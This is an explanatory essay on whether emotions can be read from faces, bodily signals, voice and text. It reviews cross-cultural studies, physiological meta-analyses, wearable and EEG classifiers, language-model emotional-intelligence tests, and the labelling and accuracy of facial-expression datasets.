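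Researchers have also asked people to describe faces in their own words. The Himba, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea often described faces as actions, such as "smiling," "looking" or "smelling," whereas Americans usually named emotions. Answers like "looking" give only weak support to some theorists' idea that people widen their eyes in fear because it helps them see danger. Only six Hadza participants mentioned vision when they saw the wide-eyed, gasping face, and *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* suggests that they may simply have been describing what the eyes were doing.

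Carlos Crivelli, a psychologist, and Sergio Jarillo, an anthropologist, chose a simpler task. They lived in the Trobriand Islands for months and learned the language so that they could work without translators. They showed each of 68 children and adolescents six photographs of faces and asked them to touch the one that showed a particular emotion, such as happiness or anger. Each child heard only one emotion word, so none could answer by elimination. The researchers gave 113 Spanish children the same task.

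| Emotion word | Trobrianders who chose the expected face | Spaniards who did | Trobrianders' most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 58% | 100% | Smiling |
| Sadness | 46% | 98% | Pouting |
| Fear | 31% | 93% | Gasping |
| Disgust | 25% | 83% | Gasping |
| Anger | 7% | 91% | Gasping |

Only 13 to 15 Trobrianders heard each word, so the 7% for anger amounts to one child out of 15 for each of two sets of photographs. The sample is too small to show that they did worse than chance, but the gap between them and the Spaniards is far too large to be an accident. The children chose the smiling face in a fifth of the anger trials, which suggests that some were guessing, or that *leya*, the Trobriand word the researchers used for anger, doesn't mean quite the same thing. The choices also included a neutral face, which received 23% of the responses for happiness and may explain why agreement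 on smiles was lower than in older studies.

The pattern was similar among the Mwani, who live on an island off Mozambique. There, 36 children heard all five words, and some saw video clips instead of photographs. The children chose the expected face 56% of the time for happiness and between 22% and 53% of the time for the other emotions.

Western observers usually read a gasping face as fear. In further experiments, Trobriand adolescents consistently took it to mean that the person was about to attack. If these findings are right, the same face signals opposite intentions in the two places, and a Western visitor could mistake a threat for fear.

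Other results point to a narrower kind of agreement. In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017), 32 Trobriand teenagers saw photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore, each of which he had published as an example of a basic emotion. The teenagers largely agreed with Americans about how pleasant and how aroused the people looked, but not about which emotions they were showing. In the pointing task, too, pleasantness and arousal accounted for nearly all the structure in the Trobrianders' choices.

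### What sorting photographs can prove

In the blog post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Steven Byrnes argues that each camp has chosen tests suited to refuting an extreme view. Ekman wanted to refute the view that expressions are arbitrary customs, like the words of a language, so he needed only to find some connection between faces and situations that holds across cultures. Barrett wants to refute the view that each emotion has exactly one innate expression, so she needs only to find that the connection is imperfect. The real connection is somewhere between zero and perfect, so both sides can keep claiming to be right.

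Byrnes thinks Ekman's stories are a good test of the first view, even if they teach people the concept of anger. A Fore man who has just learned what Americans mean by "anger" still has to work out which face goes with it, and if expressions were arbitrary, he could only guess. This defence fails if the procedure also reveals which face matches the word, as repeating the same target sound might. The stories are also a poor test of whether the Fore already divided emotions as Americans do.

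Free sorting has the opposite strengths. If people don't sort the photographs into six piles for six emotions, they probably don't find those categories obvious, but the faces may still carry universal information. The participants may have noticed the expressions and sorted by something else, or may have paid no attention to them. Cowen makes a similar point about free descriptions, noting that a person who calls a green apple "a fruit" can still see that it is green.

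The Himba result supports this, because people who knew which concepts the researchers had in mind sorted the faces more as Westerners did, so the photographs must have contained something they could use. Barrett and Gendron would reply that if people need to learn Western concepts before they perceive emotions as Westerners do, then emotion perception "is not all that universal in the first place." Both points can be true, since Byrnes's is about the information in the face and theirs is about what people make of it without help.

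Byrnes's argument doesn't explain much of the Trobriand pointing task's results, though. Those children heard an emotion word and only had to touch a face. A mistranslation could explain the result for anger, but several other words would also have to be mistranslated to explain the rest.

### Evidence for shared meanings

Some of the evidence for universality comes from studies that let people describe faces in their own words. Ekman reports that when Izard did this, people still agreed across cultures about most emotions. Jonathan Haidt and Keltner later asked people in rural India and the United States to do the same. In *Darwin’s Claim of Universals in Facial Expression Not Challenged*, Ekman and Keltner call the evidence of universality from that study clear-cut and add that it extended to embarrassment, which is not one of the usual six emotions. Keltner is describing his own work,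 and he and Ekman give no figures. The original article's title is worded a little more cautiously. It refers to "a gradient of recognition," which implies that people recognised some faces better than others.

Daniel Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues tested whether people in a remote village in Bhutan could recognise emotions in voices, and the study often comes up in debates about faces. Villagers heard a story and chose the short vocal sound that matched it, or answered "none of the above." The wrong sounds were about as pleasant or unpleasant as the right one, so villagers could not rely on valence alone. They matched sadness, disgust, fear, awe, amusement and several other emotions much as people in industrialised countries did. Barrett and Gendron allow that the "none of the above" option may have reduced the pressure to agree, but object that the stories still supplied the concepts.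 Even so, the study controls for affect better than most of Ekman's did, and it suggests that people in very different places can hear more in a voice than whether it is pleasant.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study of faces, with participants in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. (Brooks worked at Hume AI, which builds software for analysing expressions.) The researchers wanted to separate the meaning of facial movements from everything else in a photograph. An observer who sees an old man grimace at a funeral may be responding to his age or his black suit, so they asked participants to copy the faces.

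In the first stage, 5,833 participants viewed photographs from a set of 4,659, imitated the expressions on webcam and rated what the person in each photograph seemed to be feeling. They could choose from 48 emotions and mental states. About 15 people in each country copied each photograph, which produced 423,193 new pictures. Age, sex and clothing varied among copies of the same photograph, while the expression stayed roughly the same. A second group of participants then rated the copies made in their own country.

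The researchers trained a neural network to predict the average ratings from the copies alone. It predicted each country's ratings separately, without any information that *enojo* in Spanish corresponds to "anger" in English. If it predicted both words from the same facial movements, that was because people in both countries had used the words for those movements.

Brooks and colleagues found 28 patterns of facial movement that had a reliable meaning in at least one country. Twenty-one of them, including the faces for anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness, had very similar meanings in all six countries. People in three countries associated one of the other patterns with awkwardness, but people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving. The average pattern of meanings explained 63% of the variation in the individual countries' patterns. The remaining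 37% could reflect cultural differences, imperfect translation or sampling error.

This is strong evidence that people in very different modern societies read many faces in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they would do so without learning from one another. All the participants had computers and could take part in online studies, and those in three of the six countries answered in English, so they may have seen many of the same films and emojis. The Trobriand children had seen very little Western media, but there were only 68 of them. The best evidence of disagreement therefore comes from small studies of isolated societies, while the best-controlled large study covers only connected ones.

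### The same face in a different situation

Most of these experiments show a face with little or no context. In everyday life, people usually know something about the situation, which can change how they respond to the same expression.

*Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions* reports an experiment in which participants were told that either a smiling or an angry face meant they might receive an electric shock. When the smile signalled a possible shock, participants rated smiling faces just as unpleasant as angry ones. The threat also made them blink harder when startled, raised their skin conductance and slowed their hearts, regardless of whether a happy or an angry face signalled it. When the experimenters reversed the instructions, the participants' reactions reversed too.

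The participants changed what they expected to happen after a smile. They presumably still recognized the smile itself, so this doesn't show that they mistook happiness for anger. The same problem arises outside the laboratory when a person smiles while making a threat.

Context should matter even if an expression has a constant meaning, because the base rate of each emotion differs between situations. Cowen accepts that context can change how people label standard expressions, but argues that the expressions can still be informative. Constructionists make the stronger claim that the situation and the observer's concepts help determine what facial movements mean to the observer in the first place. Finding that context changes people's answers doesn't settle which account is right.

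### Where the two camps now stand

Few researchers on either side now defend a list of six emotions with one fixed face for each. Cowen, who developed his view with Keltner, Disa Sauter and Jessica Tracy, writes that even Ekman and Friesen never claimed that all expressions fall into six categories. He estimates that the six-emotion model captures at most 30% of the variation in the feelings people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise, and that a model with only valence and arousal does no better.

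Cowen's alternative is a map with many kinds of emotion that shade into one another. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later statement of the approach, puts the number at 20 or more and rejects the sharp boundaries of classic basic emotion theory. This changes how researchers should score disagreements. Cowen imagines one person who sees a face as 55% angry and 45% sad, and another who sees the reverse. They nearly agree, but a test that allows each person only one word would record a complete disagreement. That is a fair criticism of many older studies, although it can't explain why Trobriand children spread their choices for "anger" across all six faces.

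Both camps accept that people express the same emotion in several ways and that culture and context affect how others interpret a face. The Paul Ekman Group's *Are Facial Expressions Universal?* describes expressions as both universal and culture-specific. It attributes many apparent differences to display rules, Ekman's term for social rules about showing emotion. Constructionists accept that people in very different societies can usually distinguish pleasant faces from unpleasant ones.

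Researchers still disagree about what observers from different cultures share. Constructionists think the common core is affect, meaning valence and arousal, and that people learn categories such as anger from their culture. *Semantic Space Theory* treats such categories as more basic to recognising emotion than valence and arousal. Categories and affect may be hard to separate by looking at faces. *Facial expressions elicit multiplexed perceptions of emotion categories and dimensions* found that the movements people read as a particular emotion resemble those they read as having that emotion's valence and arousal. Russell (2015), in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, is more sceptical of basic emotion theory, calling it an elaboration of a folk theory that goes back at least to Aristotle.

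The debate over how many emotions there are has become a debate about statistical methods. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a methods paper from late 2025, compares Cowen and Keltner's work with its authors' own research to show how different methods can produce very different numbers of dimensions. Cowen and Keltner took 34 emotions from existing theories, searched for videos that might evoke them, and asked viewers to report their feelings using the same 34 categories. Barrett and others have suggested that Cowen and Keltner's statistical method favours finding the categories that researchers specified in advance. A similar worry applies to Brooks and colleagues, who began with 48 terms, although their analysis allowed the terms to combine in unexpected ways and many did not emerge as separate dimensions.

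### Why observers can agree and still be wrong

Even if the universalists were right and everyone on Earth gave the same answer about every face, that would show how a face looks to other people, not what the person felt. Many of these studies could not have tested this, because the people in most of Ekman's photographs, and in all of those shown to the Trobriand children, were posing. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was the one they expected. Brooks and colleagues say they set out to learn what facial movements convey to observers, not which movements are definitive evidence of an emotion.

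The two questions can have very different answers. In the pointing task, the Spanish children chose the scowling face for "anger" 91% of the time. If they had judged the photographs of scowling actors the same way, they would probably have agreed with one another but been wrong about half the time.

This agreement is some evidence that faces are connected with feelings, because otherwise it would be odd for people in six countries to interpret them so similarly. But people could also agree because they have absorbed the same stereotypes, or because they are right about something other than the feeling. On Fridlund's view, for example, everyone might correctly read a scowl as a warning, even when the person scowling isn't angry.

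Asking more people, as developers of emotion recognition systems often do when they label their training data, doesn't correct a mistake that those people share. A thousand observers give a more precise estimate than ten of how a face comes across, but if they all wrongly believe that people who scowl are usually angry, their average will contain the same mistake.

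## Do voice, body signals and text do better?

Besides scowling, an angry person may have a faster heartbeat, speak more loudly or say that she is angry. Any of these signs would be better evidence of anger than a scowl if it were more common than scowling when people are angry, or less common when they aren't.

### Looking for fingerprints in the body

The autonomic nervous system controls heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and other functions that people can't easily change at will. Traditional versions of basic emotion theory predict that each emotion produces its own pattern of changes, sometimes called a fingerprint, in this system. Constructionists predict that the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do, so someone who shouts in anger and someone who freezes in anger will show different patterns.

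*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants to find out which prediction fits better. (Barrett is one of the paper's two senior authors.) Emotions clearly affected the body, but the effects of different emotions overlapped. Two of the clearest changes during anger, in breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, were about as large during fear.

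A combination of measures might still identify an emotion when no single measure can, so the team also trained a classifier on all of them together. Each of its 241 cases was one study's average response to one emotion. The classifier classified 76 cases correctly, or 31.5%. Since 75 of the cases were anger, labeling every case "anger" would have been almost as accurate.

| Emotion in the study | Cases | Cases the classifier got right |
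|---|---|---|
| Anger | 75 | 46 (61%) |
| Sadness | 43 | 14 (33%) |
| Disgust | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Happiness | 39 | 5 (13%) |
| Fear | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Neutral | 29 | 2 (7%) |

That comparison slightly understates performance, because the classifier recognised some cases of every emotion. If each emotion counts equally, it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The data were also patchy. Most studies had recorded fewer than half of the measures, so the researchers had to fill in more than 50% of the values with the kind of algorithm that Netflix uses to recommend films.

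Defenders of fingerprints object to the way such analyses treat time. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* that an emotion may last only seconds, so averaging someone's heart rate over a whole film clip can hide it. Studies also provoke emotions in different ways and measure different parts of the body, which could blur a real pattern. Siegel and colleagues tested part of this second objection and found that differences in the studies' samples, methods and quality each explained at most 5% of the variation for any emotion they could test. But they couldn't test their own explanation directly, because few studies had recorded the situation in enough detail.

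Other reviews disagree about how specific the body's responses are. *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010) covers 134 publications and finds considerable specificity when researchers look at subtypes of each emotion. This partly supports the constructionists, since an emotion whose subtypes each have their own bodily pattern has no single fingerprint. The experiment *Feeling good* found distinct bodily profiles for five positive emotions, including awe and amusement. But *Autonomic Nervous System Activity During Positive Emotions* (2022) pooled 120 articles on 11 positive emotions and found that increases in bodily activity were weak and highly variable, or absent.

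Pasquini and colleagues tried to answer the objection about time by analysing the body second by second. They showed 45 healthy older adults five clips, each chosen to evoke one emotion. The disgust clip showed someone removing earwax, and the amusement clip a baby laughing at torn paper. They gave an algorithm eight bodily measures but no information about which clip was playing. It found five recurring states, and a different state was most common during each clip.

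When the researchers averaged everyone's data, all of the awe clip and 92% of the sad clip fell into that clip's main state. Individual viewers spent only 24% to 45% of each clip in its main state, compared with 20% if they had divided their time equally among the five states. The time they spent there was also unrelated to how strongly they reported feeling the emotion.

This is decent evidence that the body's responses have some structure that averages hide, but weaker evidence that the structure belongs to emotions. The study used only one clip per emotion, and a state that appears when people watch a baby laugh might not appear when an adult tells a joke. Weaker versions of all five states also appeared while participants sat quietly looking at a black X, so a device that detected the "awe" state would sometimes detect it in people who were doing nothing.

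### What a smartwatch or an EEG cap can tell

Bodily signals are a better guide to arousal and valence than to named emotions. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow arousal, while heart rate and the startle reflex mainly follow valence. *FEEL* (2026), which compared methods across many physiological datasets, found that software often classified arousal better than valence, though sometimes the reverse was true. The software performed relatively poorly at distinguishing four classes of emotion.

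The choice of method makes a large difference even for arousal. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) tested whether software could use wearable sensors to distinguish high from low arousal in people who were not in its training data. One standard method was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the sensors, while a simpler method scored 54% to 56%. The published figures imply that about 55% of the samples were low in arousal, so a program that always answered "low" would have matched the simpler method.

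The best system in *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) used heart and skin signals to choose among four classes and was right 53% of the time. That is above chance, but the classes came from Russell's model of valence and arousal, so even a system with a perfect score wouldn't have distinguished anger from fear.

These systems usually perform worse outside the laboratory. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) notes that accuracy often drops considerably when researchers test a system on new people, because people's bodies respond so differently. *Take it Personally* (2026) adds that systems trained in laboratories rarely work well in daily life, where people move around and feel things less clearly. Its researchers tried only to detect whether someone was having an intense emotional experience of any kind.

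Consumer smartwatches already estimate their wearers' stress. In a study led by Björn Siepe, nearly 800 people wore smartwatches for three months and answered questions about their feelings four times a day (Leiden University, 2025). The watches' stress readings were only very weakly related to the stress that most of the wearers reported, according to Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). In another study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), Garmin's stress score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they were, and plain heart rate did better.

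A watch might measure arousal correctly and still be wrong to call it stress, since excitement also raises the heart rate and arousal alone doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant. This would matter less if watches measured pleasantness, or valence, equally well. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* found that the two dimensions together explained more than 80% of the variation in how participants labelled their own emotions.

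Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, but EEG systems can still be tested against emotion labels that don't match what people felt. *See the Emotion* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns EEG signals into an emotion label and a moving outline of a face. It was the most accurate of the EEG-only systems compared on two collections of recordings. In one collection, 42 people had conversations with cues meant to bring out anger, happiness, sadness, calm or a neutral state. The labels record the intended emotion, so a participant who felt bored after an anger cue is still labelled angry. The main test on that collection also trained and tested the system on the same people, although the team separately tested it on new people.

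The face the system draws is supposed to let users see the emotion. At best, it shows what the person's face was doing, which is weak evidence of what she felt. The choice of material also makes the task easier. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers typically choose clips or stories that they expect to evoke common examples of each emotion and keep the emotions as distinct as possible. A classifier can succeed on such material and still fail to tell irritation from worry in everyday life.

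### Hearing anger in a voice

Vocal bursts are short sounds without words, such as laughs, gasps and sighs. The study in Bhutan suggested that listeners can hear more than valence in them. But job interviews and phone calls consist mostly of speech, so software for them has to rely more on prosody, the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech.

Anger may be easier to hear than to see. Judging by children filmed at home, a raised voice is more than twice as reliable a sign of anger as a scowl. But it may be no more specific to anger, because children also shout when they are excited or when their parents are in another room.

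Acted speech makes recognizing emotion from voice look easier than it is. An actor who reads a sentence angrily wants listeners to hear the anger, whereas a customer on the phone may be trying to hide it. Software trained on actors should therefore do worse on real calls, and testing it on more acted speech won't show how much worse. Recordings of spontaneous speech help, but someone still has to decide which speakers were angry. If listeners decide, the software learns which emotions people perceive, just as a face classifier does.

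### What language models know about emotions

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from vast amounts of text to continue a document or reply to a message. A face classifier might get a few seconds of the applicant's video, while a language model could get a transcript of the whole interview, in which she describes how a colleague took credit for her work. The transcript can show what she is angry about, which her face can't. European Union law doesn't count software that infers emotions from text alone as emotion recognition.

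It also changes the base rate. In the earlier example, a scowl raised the probability of anger only from 5% to 14%. Suppose that half of the people who tell a story like the applicant's are angry as they tell it. Her words alone then raise the probability from 5% to 50%. If people scowl as often as in the earlier example, a scowl raises it further to 75%, so her words contribute more than her face does.

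Language models seem to be good at this kind of reasoning. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, on five published tests. One question asks test-takers to choose what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace (presumably relief). Another asks what to do when a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in the original studies, and every model beat the human average on every test. The models took the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, so today's models would probably do better.

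All the questions for several of the tests are public, so the models may have seen them during training. Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. When 467 people took both versions of a test, the new versions were on average about as difficult as the originals, though the difference varied by test. People who did well on one version also tended to do well on the other.

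So language models know a good deal about emotions in general, but knowing what a particular user feels is harder. Alfonso is fictional, so the test's designers couldn't ask him and took the answer from appraisal theory. The answers to the other tests came from experts or from theories of emotion and conflict. A high score therefore means that a model agrees with the designers about what people typically feel or should do. A real person in Alfonso's position might be sad, for example because the unpleasant supervisor was the only one who approved his holidays.

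The questions also give the test-taker most of the information needed to identify the emotion. One describes Rachel at a concert by her favourite band, her heart beating faster and her eyes closed, wishing that the moment could last forever. A real user might type only that she is fine. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that natural conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that both the tests and the models' training data are largely Western. The scores are good evidence that a model can estimate how common an emotion is in a given situation, but not that it can tell when someone feels something different from most people.

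### When judges disagree

People who read the same message often disagree about the emotion in it. Developers have usually treated this disagreement as error and kept the most common answer. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that some of the disagreement is informative, because the message may be ambiguous.

Suppose that 60% of all possible judges would call a message angry and 40% would call it sad. If a developer asks *n* judges, the typical error in the estimated share is

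$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

With 10 judges, the estimate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and with 1,000 judges, by about 1.5. More judges reduce this error but not the disagreement itself, which stays at 60 to 40. A system that reports "angry" with 95% confidence hides that disagreement. Inoshita cites an earlier study, written with three colleagues, which found that language models capture the labels people give to emotions but not the uncertainty in them.

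From this, Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about what it means. This conclusion also depends on a moral premise, that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover, and on the person's better access to the context. Inoshita would allow the system limited authority where judges hardly disagree.

That exception is hard to defend as a rule about felt emotion, because judges can agree about a scowl and still be wrong about what the person feels. A stronger reason to believe the person is what she knows about herself and her situation.

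### Adding the channels together

*Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why a chatbot may misread a user who only types. She may play down her feelings, be sarcastic, or have trouble identifying what she feels, a condition known as alexithymia. Text also lacks tone of voice and gestures.

One system adds a camera to a DeepSeek language model. The commercial program FaceReader estimates the user's valence, arousal and emotions from her face, and the system averages these estimates and inserts them into the model's instructions. Five people tried it in a pilot study of its usability and how empathetic it seemed. Neither quality depends on reading the face correctly, since a sympathetic reply from this system or a companion chatbot can please someone who wasn't upset. The system also discards contradictory signals before they reach the model, which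 removes noise but might also remove signs that the user has mixed feelings.

Whether a second channel helps depends on how much new information it adds. If *X* is a scowl and *B* is a bodily response, the odds of anger are

$$\frac{P(E \mid X, B)}{P(\text{not } E \mid X, B)} = \frac{P(X \mid E)}{P(X \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(B \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

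as long as the two signals are independent once one knows whether the person is angry. In the earlier example, the ratio for a scowl was 3. For the body, the results from Siegel and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their classifier answered "anger" for 61% of the anger cases and 26% of the others, a ratio of about 2.4. With a base rate of 5%, the odds are 3 × 2.4 × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.37, which is a probability of 27%. Adding the body nearly doubles the 14% from the scowl alone, but a person with both signs is still probably not angry.

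Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the classifier used group averages, and one person's readings are noisier. The signals are also probably not independent. Someone struggling with a hard question may frown and have a faster pulse for the same reason, in which case the pulse adds little information. Combining channels works best when they fail for different reasons, so adding a transcript to a camera recording is more useful than adding heart-monitor data.

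### Checking against the person's own word

Context can prevent many of a face classifier's mistakes. If the input shows that the applicant is doing mental arithmetic, there is a good explanation for her scowl other than anger. But an applicant who hides her anger from the camera can also keep it out of her words. Her pulse is harder to control, but nervousness could raise it as much as anger would.

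Mixed feelings are a problem for any system that has to choose one label. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, viewers often reported several positive emotions during clips that the researchers had chosen to evoke only one. A language model can describe a mixture in a sentence, for example that a mother is proud of her daughter and sad that she is leaving home. Whether the description is true still depends on what the mother would say, and people with alexithymia may not be able to say what they feel.

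Self-report therefore remains the standard for felt emotion, despite its faults. Bodily measures can't replace it. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) note in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* that earlier experiments found little evidence that people's reported feelings and bodily responses go together. When a watch indicates stress but its wearer reports none, no third measure can show which is right. A system that learns to predict self-reports will also learn to reproduce their errors.

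A system might identify a person's emotion more accurately than she does. People sometimes deny that they are angry and admit an hour later that they were. If a system's labels predicted those later admissions better than people's first answers did, that would be good evidence that it had detected something they had missed. But the researchers would have to hide the labels from participants until the end, because Inoshita warns that a machine's label can sometimes replace a person's own understanding of what she feels.

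## What the training labels and accuracy scores measure

To build a facial expression classifier, developers collect thousands of pictures of faces, either posed by volunteers or taken from the web, and attach an emotion word to each. They train a neural network on most of the pictures so that its answers tend to match the attached words, then test it on the rest. Its accuracy is the share of the test pictures for which its answer matches the attached word.

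If annotators chose the labels by looking at the faces, a perfect score would mean that the network always gives the annotators' answer. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, defines the task as recognising the displayed expression and treats inferring what someone feels as a separate problem.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let *a* be the network's accuracy against the labels and *v* the share of labels that match what people felt. The share of the network's answers that match what people felt, *t*, must then satisfy

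$$a + v - 1 \;\le\; t \;\le\; 1 - |a - v|$$

Suppose a network scores 92% against the labels, but only half the labels match what people felt. The network would be right about feelings between 42% and 58% of the time, depending on whether the labels it disagrees with are right or wrong. A network with a perfect score would be exactly as accurate about feelings as the annotators. For the best-known collections of web images, nobody knows how accurate the annotators were, because nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt.

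One benchmark in the review, Hume-Reaction, uses people's own reports of their reactions. The best test result that Georgiou and colleagues list is an average correlation of 0.53 between predicted and reported intensity, which corresponds to explaining roughly 28% of the variation in reported intensity. This figure isn't directly comparable with an accuracy score, because the task is to predict intensity rather than choose one word for a face, but it is a better guide to how much software can learn about feelings.

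### Where the labels come from

The oldest collections contain posed faces. JAFFE, from the late 1990s, has 213 photographs of ten Japanese women making expressions that researchers requested. Labels like these record a definite fact, the instruction given, but a woman told to look angry is probably not angry. A table in *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) lists a system that reached 93% accuracy on CK+, another widely used laboratory collection.

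Recruiting volunteers to pose is slow, so researchers turned to search engines. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how two researchers built FER-2013 by searching Google for 184 emotion words, such as "enraged" and "blissful," combined with words for age, sex or ethnicity. The emotion word became the picture's label, and people then removed pictures that didn't seem to fit.

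Search words are poor labels unless annotators check the images. When Mollahosseini and colleagues searched for angry faces to build AffectNet, annotators labeled only 12% of the results angry and 30% happy. EmotioNet's labels come from software that detects action units in web images and applies a rule. For example, a face with units 1, 2, 12 and 25 is labeled "happily surprised." A classifier's accuracy on those labels measures how well it reproduces the rule.

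The table gives the highest scores in the review for ordinary training and the standard test pictures.

| Dataset | Faces | Source of the labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER-2013 | 35,887 web images | Search words, checked by people | 74.1% |
| FER+ | The same images | Ten paid annotators per image | 91.6% |
| RAF-DB | About 30,000 images from Flickr | About 40 annotators per image | 92.6% |
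| AffectNet | 450,000 labelled web images | Usually one annotator per image | 68.4% (seven categories), 68.5% (eight) |

The first two rows contain the same photographs, so the faces and the feelings behind them are the same in both. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, relabelled FER-2013 to create FER+ because they considered the original labels unreliable. Newer networks hold the FER+ record, so the new labels may not explain the whole 17-point difference.

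### How far annotators agree

Goodfellow tested people on FER-2013 and found that they matched its labels about 65% of the time, plus or minus five points. They did only slightly better, at 68%, on 1,500 pictures of his laboratory colleagues acting out expressions, where the intended answer was certain. The winning model in the 2013 contest scored 71%. *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016) reports that another group of annotators matched the FER-2013 labels only 58% of the time.

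Agreement can be even lower on other material. For *Chehre* (2026), 1,242 participants from a North American university watched videos of facial expressions and picked the label that fitted best. Their agreement was 0.305, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of AffectNet's 12 trained annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the images and agreed on 60.7% of them. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80%, and fell to 51% for neutral ones. Annotators often confused fear with surprise.

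Georgiou and colleagues note that the best AffectNet scores, at about 68%, are close to this level of agreement, and suggest that the labels may be holding the scores down. It may look odd that software beats the agreement between two people, but it doesn't need any special insight to do so. If a share $p_k$ of annotators would choose label *k* for a face, then

$$P(\text{two annotators agree}) = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = \max_k p_k$$

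where the accuracy is against one annotator's label. If 60% would say "angry" and 40% "sad," two annotators agree 52% of the time, but a program that always answers "angry" is right 60% of the time. (The AffectNet figures aren't strictly comparable, since the annotators had eleven options, including "uncertain" and "no face.")

Some of AffectNet's labels are also arbitrary. When two annotators disagreed about an image in the original test set, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the label that matched the word used to search for the image. If neither label matched, they picked one at random. By their figures, they did this for about 28% of the set. Current scores mostly come from a separate validation set, where one annotator's label counts as the correct answer.

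### From the laboratory to everyday life

The best systems reach 92.5% on two collections of laboratory videos, but only 52.6% and 58.5% on two large collections of clips from outside the laboratory. The gap is partly due to the number of categories, which is six in the laboratory tests and seven and eleven in the others.

A fairer comparison keeps the categories the same. In *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) trained a classifier on posed faces from CK+ and tested it on RAF-DB, their own collection of everyday faces. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six emotions. A classifier trained on RAF-DB and tested on CK+ was right 62% of the time. FACS coders found that the everyday faces showed more varied movements than the posed ones.

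The classifier was simple even for 2017, but much better ones still lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. A leading network scores 92% on RAF-DB when trained on that dataset, but 76% when trained on AffectNet. Its score on AffectNet falls from 66% to 48% when it is trained on RAF-DB instead. Both datasets come from the web, so posing in a laboratory can't explain these drops. The pictures differ, and the two groups of annotators may also have used the emotion words differently.

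RAF-DB is an exception to the low scores on everyday faces, probably partly because of how Li and colleagues built it. They recruited 315 students and university staff, trained them for an hour and collected about 40 labels for each face. An algorithm then estimated each annotator's reliability. It started from the majority answer, gave more weight to annotators who tended to match it, recalculated the answers and repeated the process. Li and colleagues kept the labels of 285 of the 315 annotators. This method removes careless answers, but it would also rate someone as unreliable for noticing something that most others missed.

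Li and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, of 0.966 for the labels. Alpha rises with the number of annotators, so a high value doesn't require near-unanimity. With 40 annotators, an average correlation of about 0.4 between any two would be enough to produce 0.966. They also put faces with one clear emotion in a separate set from those with two. The 92.6% comes from the first set, so the test leaves out many of the hardest faces.

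*DFEW* (2020), a collection of film clips, similarly gives a clip a single label only if more than six of ten annotators chose it, which leaves 12,059 of about 16,000 clips. This is reasonable for teaching a network clear examples, but someone who uses the network to assess job applicants can't leave out those whose faces are hard to read.

### An audit of the pictures

Many of the faces in these "in-the-wild" collections are posed too. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) randomly sampled 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion. They counted an open-mouthed smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised. For other expressions, they looked for signs of posing such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a person staring into the camera under bright artificial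 light.

By these criteria, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed. These figures are rough because people can raise their cheeks on purpose, and a polite smile without raised cheeks may be spontaneous. Happy faces are also far more common in the full datasets than in the samples, so the overall shares of posed images could differ. Even so, the audit is good evidence that a high score on web images doesn't show how well software recognizes spontaneous expressions.

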